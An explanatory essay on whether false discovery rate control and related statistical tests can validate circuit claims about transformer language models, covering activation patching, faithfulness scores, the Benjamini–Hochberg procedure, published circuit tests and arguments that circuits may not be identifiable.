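# Can tests that control the false discovery rate validate circuit claims about neural networks?

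## Circuits, patching and the false discovery rate

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Many of their results are circuit claims, which say that certain components of the network, joined by certain connections, do a particular job, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Each circuit claim includes a smaller claim about every connection in the circuit, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of candidate connections. Geneticists face a similar problem when they screen thousands of genes at once, and they commonly handle it by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of their reported findings that are false. It is natural to want the same control for circuit claims.

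### The network as a graph

Most of the circuits in question come from transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps. Its attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position on its own. Both steps add to the vector and neither replaces it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l, for any one token, as

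h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where a is what the attention heads add and f is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later papers take this view of the model from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

The input to a head in layer 9 is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of every earlier head and MLP, so a researcher can isolate what one head in layer 2 contributed to that input and change only that. This justifies drawing an arrow from each component to every later component, however many layers lie between them. In the resulting computational graph, the components are nodes, and an edge is a connection along which one component's output reaches another.

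A head needs three separate edges from each source because it uses its input in three ways. Its query and key together determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and its value determines what the head copies from there. With this convention, GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 32,491 edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives the counting method. If the layers are numbered b = 0 to 11, layer b has 1 + 13b sources before it: the input, plus twelve heads and one MLP for every earlier layer. Twelve heads with three inputs each make 36 × (1 + 13b) edges into the layer's attention, or 31,320 over all layers. The MLP of layer b receives from the same sources and from the twelve heads in its own layer, which adds 1,014 edges over all layers. The output receives from all 157 nodes before it, which brings the total to 32,491.

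Other conventions give very different edge counts for the same network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph of 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small because it gives each attention layer one shared input instead of thirty-six. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes a separate copy of every node for each token position, which gives about 593,000 edges for short sentences in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, a larger model. The choice of convention changes the number of hypotheses to test without changing what the network computes.

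### A circuit for one kind of sentence

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the behaviour is called indirect object identification.

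The model's score on each sentence was the logit difference, which here is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong one, "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

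Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which are central to the explanation. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the final position, where it steers attention away from both occurrences. Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit is less compact than the number of heads suggests. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph, and warn that circuits traced by hand probably include some superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

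### Activation patching

The evidence for circuits comes largely from activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal value during a run of the model and measure the change in output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calls it a central experimental tool, though the paper is mostly about its limits.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which the indirect object task illustrates well. A researcher takes the sentence about Mary and John and a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Sarah and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and stores its internal values, then runs it on the first sentence and overwrites the value at one chosen place with the stored one. If the logit difference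 between "Mary" and "John" falls sharply, that place carried information about the names that the model was using. If the difference barely changes, the place either carried no such information or the model could do without it.

The chosen place can be a node or an edge. Patching a node replaces a component's output for everything downstream, so a head that feeds forty later components changes the input of all forty. Patching an edge replaces that output only as it arrives at one destination, and the other thirty-nine still receive the original. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the rule compactly. Let z(u) be the output of node u in the current run and z′(u) its output on the other sentence, and let i(e) be 1 for an edge that stays intact and 0 for one under the patch. The input to a node v is then the sum, over all edges e from some u to v, of

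i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u).

This is the ordinary model run on the first sentence when every i(e) is 1, and on the second when every i(e) is 0. Setting a single i(e) to 0 tests a single edge. The edge effect is the resulting change in the output score, averaged over a stated set of prompts and replacement values.

Instead of another prompt's activation, researchers also commonly insert the component's mean output over a set of prompts, or zero. The choice determines what information the patch removes. A mean over sentences with random names removes information about which names occurred, since that varies from sentence to sentence, but it preserves whatever the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. Zero removes both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that zero is the right replacement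 for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, and that the mean is right for those who take that step as given and want to know how the model selects between names.

A second consideration is how far the patch pushes the model from any state it would normally be in. Zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues found that patching with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value as a built-in offset, so they used means. Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from real prompts, arguing that a mean may also be a value the component never takes. Hanna and colleagues also patch with real prompts but expect means to give similar results. But on the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with activations from other prompts than with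 means, though the difference was statistically significant only when they patched nodes.

The direction of patching also matters. The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, inserts values from the altered sentence into a run on the original to see what breaks. Denoising inserts original values into a run on the altered sentence to see what restores the answer. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both, while denoising either one alone achieves nothing. If A and B are backups for each other, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising them one at a time finds neither. Real networks contain backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A measured effect near zero is therefore weak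 evidence that a component plays no part.

Conmy and colleagues turned edge patching into an algorithm, ACDC, that produces a whole circuit. Working backwards from the output, it patches each node's incoming edges one at a time. It permanently deletes an edge if the deletion raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold τ. (This divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.) On a task about completing year ranges, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The user sets τ, and a lower value gives a bigger circuit. Comparing the change with τ is not a statistical test, because the rule does not account for how much the change would vary with a fresh sample of prompts.

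### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has a circuit, the usual check is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is replaced. For the indirect object task Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with means over sentences with random names. The logit difference dropped from 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of it. Hanna and colleagues use a version that also suits other tasks,

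(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on the original prompts and b′ its score on the altered ones. They look for circuits that reach at least 85% on 1–2% of the edges, which for GPT-2 small means roughly 325 to 650.

Miller and colleagues recomputed the 87% under other reasonable settings and found that it changed a great deal. Wang and colleagues had patched nodes, and patching edges instead raises the score substantially. When edges are patched at the token positions that the circuit specifies, arguably the most literal test of the original claim, the median is well above 100%, which means that the circuit gives a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model does. Patching at all positions lowers the score. Averaging the logit differences first and then taking the ratio also gives a lower number than taking a ratio for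 each sentence and averaging those. On single sentences the recovered share sometimes reaches tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

A more basic difficulty for questions about edges is that faithfulness is a property of the whole circuit. A highly faithful circuit can contain edges that do nothing, and it can also lack parts that matter. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, and it matched the full model's score about as well as their complete circuit did. Anyone who wants to know which individual edges belong has to run a statistical test on each one.

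### Testing one edge

A statistical test tries to reject a null hypothesis, for example that an edge has no effect on the behaviour. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of such tests for circuits and equivalently defines the p-value as the smallest error level at which the test would reject the null hypothesis.

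Suppose a researcher patches one edge on ten independently drawn sentences, and the logit difference falls all ten times. If the patch were just as likely to raise the score as to lower it, ten changes in the same direction would have probability 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. That is the p-value, and by the usual convention of rejecting below 0.05 the edge counts as a discovery. (Equal chances of a rise and a fall is only one possible null hypothesis for an edge, and the choice among them matters.)

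A test at level 0.05 rejects a true null hypothesis one time in twenty. Most people would accept that error rate for a single edge. Suppose a researcher tests every edge in the graph of GPT-2 small for some behaviour in which no edge plays any part. All 32,491 null hypotheses are true, and the expected number of false discoveries is 32,491 × 0.05, or about 1,625. The resulting "circuit" would be about one and a half times the size of the 1,041-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues counted for indirect objects, and every edge in it would be a false discovery. On the graph with separate token positions, the expected number of false discoveries would be close to 30,000.

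### Two ways to limit the errors

The older remedy controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. Without correction, this probability grows quickly with the number of tests, reaching 40% for ten independent tests of true nulls at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction runs each of m tests at level α/m, so the probability of any false rejection is at most m × α/m = α, however the tests depend on one another. Shi and colleagues use this correction when they test whether a circuit contains superfluous edges.

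The Bonferroni correction sets a strict cut-off. For 32,491 edges and α = 0.05, an edge needs a p-value below about 0.0000015. In the example with the falling logit difference, six sentences in agreement would be enough to pass the uncorrected test, but passing the corrected test would take twenty-one. An edge with a strong and uniform effect can meet that requirement, since prompts are easy to generate. Edges with weaker or more variable effects need far more data, and with a fixed set of prompts many of them will fail the test.

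Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate when some of the tested effects are real. Let R be the number of null hypotheses that a procedure rejects, and V the number of those that are true. The FDR is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero. A researcher who controls the FDR at 5% accepts some false edges among those reported, as long as they make up at most 5% of them on average. If every null hypothesis is true, any rejection makes V/R equal to 1, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

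Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure, BH for short, in 1995. For a target level q, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × q/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Among m tests, at most about m × t true nulls should have p-values below a cut-off t by chance. If k p-values fall below t, the false share is therefore at most about m × t/k. This bound is at most q when t is at most k × q/m, which is the limit BH uses.

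Here is the procedure on ten edges with q = 0.05, next to the alternatives.

| Rank k | p-value | BH limit (k × 0.005) | Uncorrected (p ≤ 0.05) | BH | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.015 | keep | keep | – |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | keep | keep | – |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | keep | keep | – |
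| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | keep | – | – |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | – | – | – |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | – | – | – |

Uncorrected testing keeps six edges, BH five and Bonferroni two. BH drops the sixth edge because a cut-off of 0.045 would let through up to 0.45 false edges on average, or 7.5% of the six kept, which is over the target. A cut-off of 0.024 would let through up to 0.24, or 4.8% of the five kept. BH keeps every edge up to the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022, above its limit of 0.020, BH would still have kept that edge because the fifth qualifies.

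The cut-off also adapts to the data. If BH keeps 400 edges out of 32,491, the largest p-value it accepts can be as high as 0.0006, about 400 times the Bonferroni limit. On a graph with few real effects, BH is nearly as strict as Bonferroni. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits only the average share of false edges over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and any single list may contain a larger share. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent p-values, but tests on one network share prompts and components, so their p-values are unlikely to be independent. Statisticians have since developed procedures for dependent tests. Some of these replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

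*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026, a different Wang from the one behind the indirect object circuit) applied BH at 5% to 28,512 possible connections between the heads of GPT-2 small and selected 1,051. If the guarantee holds, about fifty of those are false on average. The p-values come from the model's weights alone, with no prompt and no patching. An edge counts as a discovery if one head's output directions line up with another's input directions unusually well for pairs at that distance, so a false discovery is a pair whose alignment is ordinary. The test doesn't directly show whether the model uses a connection when predicting "Mary" or "John".

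Suppose someone patches every edge of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, computes 32,491 p-values, runs BH and publishes 300 edges with the label "FDR at most 10%". If the label is correct, about 30 of the 300 edges may be false, on average. What would a reader learn about the network from that list?

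## The case for testing circuits statistically

A reader of that list would at least know how much of it could be due to chance. Supporters of statistical testing think circuit papers usually leave this out. They see a circuit claim as an empirical claim about how a network behaves over a population of prompts and interventions, but researchers test only a sample of them.

### What a single score leaves out

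According to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, researchers usually sample a few thousand pairs of prompts and a few thousand interventions, then report one number without a margin of error. They also seldom fix the procedure beforehand. They look at results as they come in, adjust the set of prompts and hunt for counterexamples. These practices are sensible, but every extra look makes a misleading result more likely to arise by chance. Asiaee therefore proposes confidence bounds for patching effects that stay valid under such monitoring.

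Choosing the best of many candidate circuits can by itself produce an impressive score. Suppose a researcher has twenty candidates, each of which really recovers 80% of the model's score, and measures each one with a standard error of five percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the twenty will score about 89% on average. That is above the 85% that Hanna and colleagues look for, and a reader who sees only the best score can't adjust for the other nineteen. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that people increasingly propose interpretability methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance, where an unstable point estimate could create unjustified confidence in a model.

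A circuit can also score well when it rests on an untested hypothesis. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that standard methods can merge different mechanisms into a single circuit when the prompt set mixes examples that the model processes through those different mechanisms. The merged circuit was about as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal that the assumption of one mechanism was wrong.

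Some statisticians have reached a similar view. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) compare the search for a circuit to variable selection, in which an analyst picks a few useful variables out of a very large number. They write that many current findings about circuits rest on small sets of examples or qualitative assessments, which raises the worry that researchers cherry-pick or fit their interpretations to particular inputs. They suggest that statisticians develop multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons, but the suggestion is one sentence in a long review and they propose no method. The comparison is still somewhat persuasive because variable selection had the same problem. Many selection procedures, they note elsewhere, do not control the false discovery rate unless someone adds a device for that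 purpose.

A hypothesis test requires the researcher to specify, before seeing the result, a null hypothesis, a statistic and which values of that statistic would count as a refutation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, was an early step in this direction. It converts an informal account of which parts of a model do what into a formal correspondence between computational graphs, then tests that correspondence by systematically replacing the model's internal values. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed the first full set of statistical tests for circuits.

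### Five tests

Shi and colleagues begin with three properties of an ideal circuit. It performs the task as well as the model does, the model cannot perform the task without it, and it contains no redundant edges. They derive a strict test from each property and add two others, which are more flexible and compare the circuit with random circuits. Below, s(M) is the full model's score on a prompt, s(C) is the circuit's score on it, and the complement is everything in the computational graph outside the circuit.

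The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model. If the two were interchangeable, each would score higher on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < ε,

with ε set to 0.1, so any true share between 40% and 60% counts as equivalent. The statistic is the distance of the observed share from one half. Its reference distribution is binomial with a success probability of 0.6, the edge of what the null hypothesis allows. The size of the differences plays no part. A circuit that falls short of the model by a hair on every prompt will fail, while one that makes large errors in both directions can pass.

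For the independence test, the researcher knocks out the circuit and scores what remains, called the complement, on the same prompts as the full model. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent across prompts. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of association that also picks up nonlinear relationships. To get a reference distribution, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts, which destroys any real association, and recomputes HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real data. A small p-value doesn't necessarily mean that the complement can still do the task, because an awkward sentence might lower both scores.

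The minimality test checks whether each edge in a circuit is necessary. Let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in the score of circuit C when edge e is removed. An edge counts as necessary if its δ is above a threshold, which the user picks in ACDC. Shi and colleagues wanted to derive the threshold from edges known to be unnecessary, but the purpose of the test is to find such edges in the circuit, so they create some. They add to the circuit a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one new edge, to form an inflated circuit. Then they remove one of the new edges at random and record the change in score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of δ for edges that presumably do nothing. Statisticians would call these edges negative controls. The knockoff method, which Maleki and colleagues describe as a way to control the FDR in regression, likewise adds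 fake variables to the real ones for comparison.

The null hypothesis for an edge e of the circuit is that it matters more than most of these additions:

P(δ(e, C) > δ(added edge, inflated circuit)) > q,

where q is 0.9. The statistic is the share of added edges that e beats, and the reference distribution is binomial with success probability 0.9. If the share is significantly below 90%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the edge counts as unnecessary. A single unnecessary edge makes the whole circuit fail, so Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction over all the edges of the circuit.

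The correction makes little difference, even though it lowers the significance level to about 0.00005 for a circuit of 1,041 edges. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 added edges for each circuit in GPT-2 small. With that many draws, an edge fails if it beats fewer than about 88.8% of them, compared with 89.5% without the correction. The sample in this test consists of added edges, which a computer can generate without limit. The test treats the average over prompts as exact, so the p-value does not reflect how much δ would change on a new set of prompts.

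The more flexible tests set a lower standard for a circuit. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the probability of the circuit being more faithful to the model than a random circuit is at most 0.9. To build a random circuit, Shi and colleagues take random walks through the graph from input to output and collect the paths until they have a chosen number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits, and the test statistic is the share that the candidate beats. The reference distribution is again binomial, and the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the random circuits to reject the null at the 0.05 level. The test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger.

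The partial necessity test makes the same comparison for removal. Its null hypothesis is that knocking out the circuit hurts faithfulness more than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time. The statistic is the share of random circuits whose removal does less damage, and the binomial calculation is the same. The random circuits come from either the circuit's complement or the whole model, and the choice affects what passing the test means.

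### Six circuits

Shi and colleagues ran the tests on six published circuits. Two belong to compiled models, in which a program called Tracr has translated a short algorithm into transformer weights, so that researchers know the right circuit in advance. One of these models reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. The other four circuits come from trained models:

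- The induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer, continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley".
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect object circuit, in GPT-2 small, is the one that Wang and colleagues traced.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes a range of years with a later year.

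| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit beat the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, reversal | pass (by design) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Compiled, proportion | pass (by design) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass (disputed) |
| Indirect object | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
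| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (0.000) | fail |

By this count, the compiled circuits pass all three strict tests, the induction circuit passes two, the docstring circuit passes one, and the two circuits in GPT-2 small pass none. A circuit can recover most of the model's average score and still fail the equivalence test if it falls slightly short on most prompts.

Some of the passes need qualification because Shi and colleagues could not apply the equivalence test to the compiled circuits. These circuits reproduce their models' output exactly, so neither circuit nor model ever scores higher than the other. Applied literally, the test's formula would reject these perfect circuits, since the probability that the circuit scores higher is zero.

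The paper's table of results is also easy to misread, because its caption wrongly defines a tick as a rejection of the null hypothesis. A tick means that the circuit passed the test. In the strict tests a rejection counts against the circuit, so by the caption's definition the compiled circuits would have failed all of them. In the appendix, retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing the independence test, and the circuits with ticks for independence have p-values of 0.669 and 1.000, far too high for a rejection. Shi and colleagues kept the same caption in the NeurIPS version.

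The docstring circuit's one pass, on minimality, is harder to defend because the main text and appendix disagree. The main text calls the circuit minimal, though it also says that a small subset of the circuit's edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness. According to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the added ones. If the appendix is right, the docstring circuit passes none of the strict tests.

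A circuit can fail the minimality test because of one spare edge in a thousand, so the number of spare edges is more informative than a pass or fail. Shi and colleagues removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit stayed faithful until about 50% of its edges were gone, even though it was already Conmy and colleagues' simplified version of an earlier circuit. The indirect object circuit could lose about 20%, or some 200 of its 1,041 edges, with little effect. Conmy and colleagues had suspected that circuits traced by hand contain superfluous edges, and these results support that suspicion. In the indirect object circuit, faithfulness did not decline steadily as more edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues attributed to complications such as heads that make the right answer less likely.

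All four circuits from trained models did better against random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model, and the docstring and induction circuits beat random ones at 30% of the model's size. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary subgraphs, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A random circuit with 90% of the edges will almost never include all of a thousand particular edges, so it will usually lack something the model needs.

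Knocking out any of the four circuits also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the complement. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits came from the whole model. Strangely, for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the complete model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. This may be because replacing everything amounts to an ordinary run on the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts in one run and can push the score further off. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

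### What a pass is worth

In most experiments, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, for example that a drug doesn't work, and researchers must reject it to claim a discovery. The three strict tests instead use favourable claims as their null hypotheses: that the circuit matches the model, that the complement's score is independent of the model's, and that the edge matters. A circuit passes unless there is enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier.

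A researcher who wanted a circuit to pass the equivalence test could improve the odds by using fewer prompts. For example, a circuit that beats the model on only a quarter of all prompts is well outside the permitted 40–60%. With twenty prompts, the test rejects a circuit only if it wins at most three times or at least seventeen times, so this one would pass about 77% of the time. With a hundred prompts, it would pass about 7% of the time.

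Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a failure in this way, which statisticians call a Type II error. This hardly affects their conclusions about equivalence, since all four circuits from trained models failed that test. It matters more for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test. That circuit's data consisted of only 40 text sequences, and its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for the indirect object and docstring circuits, which failed. (HSIC values from different tasks are only roughly comparable.) Knocking out the induction circuit may remove everything relevant, or 40 sequences may have been too few to reveal what was left.

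Drug regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to show that a generic drug is equivalent to the original. Their null hypothesis is that the two drugs differ, so a manufacturer with too little data fails. An equivalence test for circuits could similarly take as its null hypothesis that the true share of wins lies outside 40–60%. An even split over eighty prompts would be enough to reject it.

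The Bonferroni correction makes the minimality test slightly easier for a circuit to pass, because a rejection in this test marks an edge as superfluous. In a search for edges, the correction would instead guard against false ones. Here it doesn't limit how many superfluous edges survive. An irrelevant edge that behaves like the random additions has about an 11% chance of beating enough of them to look necessary, so about 22 out of 200 such edges in a circuit would survive. To publish a list of edges with a bounded share of false ones, researchers need to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the edge is irrelevant, for each edge on the list.

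Even a circuit that legitimately passes a minimality test may not be minimal in the strongest sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks its faithfulness, a stronger one requires this of every component, and the strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist. Removing edges one at a time cannot establish the strongest notion. It can also understate how much the edges matter together. In the largest docstring circuit in *Circuit Condensation*, no single removal lowered accuracy by five percentage points or more, so every edge looks dispensable by that standard, but the model may not be able to do without all of them at once. To settle exact minimality for 19 small circuits, *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset of edges, 5,952 in total.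 This was feasible for circuits of up to 13 edges, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional edge, so the method is infeasible for a circuit with a thousand.

All five tests also take the experimental setup as given. Shi and colleagues warn that a different setup can lead to very different conclusions, and that researchers could misuse the tests by p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Someone who tries several prompt sets and replacement values, then reports only the combination under which the circuit passes, is again picking the best result out of many.

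### How later work has used and revised the tests

Later researchers have mostly borrowed parts of this scheme or built alternatives to it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites Shi and colleagues for the definition of a circuit as a subgraph that keeps performance within a set margin. Because the circuit found can depend heavily on the margin and the metric, the paper gives every edge a numerical weight instead of classifying it as in or out of the circuit. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to find circuits, includes an informal version of the sufficiency test. It replaces the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size and finds that the random subgraph is unfaithful.

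Other recent work still relies on the criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022: faithfulness, completeness (no important part is missing) and minimality. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to a circuit with 67 attention heads. An early version of one control used replacement values so far from the heads' normal outputs that the test no longer distinguished good sets of heads from bad ones, and the researchers corrected it. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, in which a head can count as necessary once others are removed, and they do not present the 67 heads as a minimal set. They did check whether the chosen heads still worked on prompts that were not used to choose them, which guards against some of the selection effects that worry statisticians.

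Two papers from 2026 test individual edges with the usual kind of null hypothesis, that the connection is uninteresting. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) tests connections between neurons in very small classifiers and calculates the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. A classifier with eight neurons has 56 ordered pairs to test, so with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.01 level, no pair can reach significance with fewer than 13 inputs, however strong the effect. If a connection changes its target on half the inputs, the test needs about 70 inputs to have a 50% chance of detecting it. If the connection changes its target on less than about 29% of inputs, more data will not help, because the test responds to the typical change, which is then zero. Such a test could therefore miss a connection in a language model that matters only for certain names or sentences.

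Wang's map of GPT-2 small shows how much the results depend on the reference distribution. Against a theoretical null distribution, 47% of the candidate pairs of heads were significant and would have gone on the map, so Wang compared candidates with ordinary pairs from the same network instead. The edges that Shi and colleagues added serve a similar purpose, since they show what an unremarkable edge looks like in the network being tested.

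None of this accounts for selection. A random circuit is a weak baseline for a circuit found by search, because the search kept the best of many candidates while the random circuit is a single draw. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a null distribution that repeats the selection. The researchers randomly swap the labels "high" and "low" within matched pairs, rerun the entire selection procedure on the scrambled data, and score whatever it selects. If none of 99 scrambled runs does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/100. Because the scrambled runs also benefit from selection, picking the best of twenty candidates would not give the real result an advantage. The researchers then correct for the number of hypotheses with Holm's method, a somewhat less strict version of Bonferroni's. As the paper notes, a significant result does not prove that the selected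 mechanism is the only one.

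## The case that testing cannot settle which circuit is right

Some researchers think that testing cannot establish that a mechanism is the only one, or the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that many common questions about a network's internals have several incompatible answers that fit the evidence equally well.

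### The salmon

The title refers to a famous brain-imaging experiment. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports scanning a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between task and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would pass by chance on average, and false positives tend to cluster because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated. No voxels passed when the researchers applied BH or controlled the family-wise error rate, even with the error level relaxed to 25%.

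*Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that the salmon study's only message was to correct for multiple tests, although people often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. On the article's reading, the salmon study is an argument for running BH on circuits. Méloux and colleagues agree that correction solved the problem in the salmon study, but they think it was an easy case.

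In their own version of the experiment, they gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe beat chance on sentences it had not seen, even though the network had learned nothing. In a larger run with 1,000 sentences, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than random versions of the model.

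BH would not remove this result. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about their input words, and those words predict the sentiment. The activations therefore predict sentiment too, and a correct test should detect this. The mistake is to conclude that the network has computed the sentiment.

### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and describe the task of finding one by three choices. The first, μ, is a probability distribution over the questions an explanation has to answer, such as what the model outputs after a particular patch. The others are a set of admissible explanations, for example all subgraphs of the computational graph, and a measure D of the distance between two answers. The average error of an explanation e is then

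L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ,

and the best explanation is the one with the lowest L. Faithfulness is a special case in which the only question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

Estimation error arises because researchers test a limited number of prompts and interventions, so the explanation that does best in their sample may not have the lowest L. More data reduces this error, and FDR control reduces part of it by limiting how many edges without an effect are selected by chance. It does not limit how many real edges the tests miss. It also leaves the measured effects of the selected edges too large on average, just as the best score among twenty equally good circuits is too high. Bennett and colleagues gave the same warning about voxels in the journal version of the salmon study.

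With misspecification, even the best admissible explanation has a high L. Suppose a behaviour depends on patterns spread across many heads. No subgraph made of whole heads would describe it well, yet patching could still find hundreds of edges with real effects, and BH would list them. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the remaining error of the best explanation they found.

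An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the available observations and interventions. When several explanations share the lowest L, the one a method returns depends on details such as the order of the search, and collecting more prompts does not help. Méloux and colleagues consider this non-identifiability the underlying cause of most of the field's problems, including explanations that change with small design choices or fail on new data.

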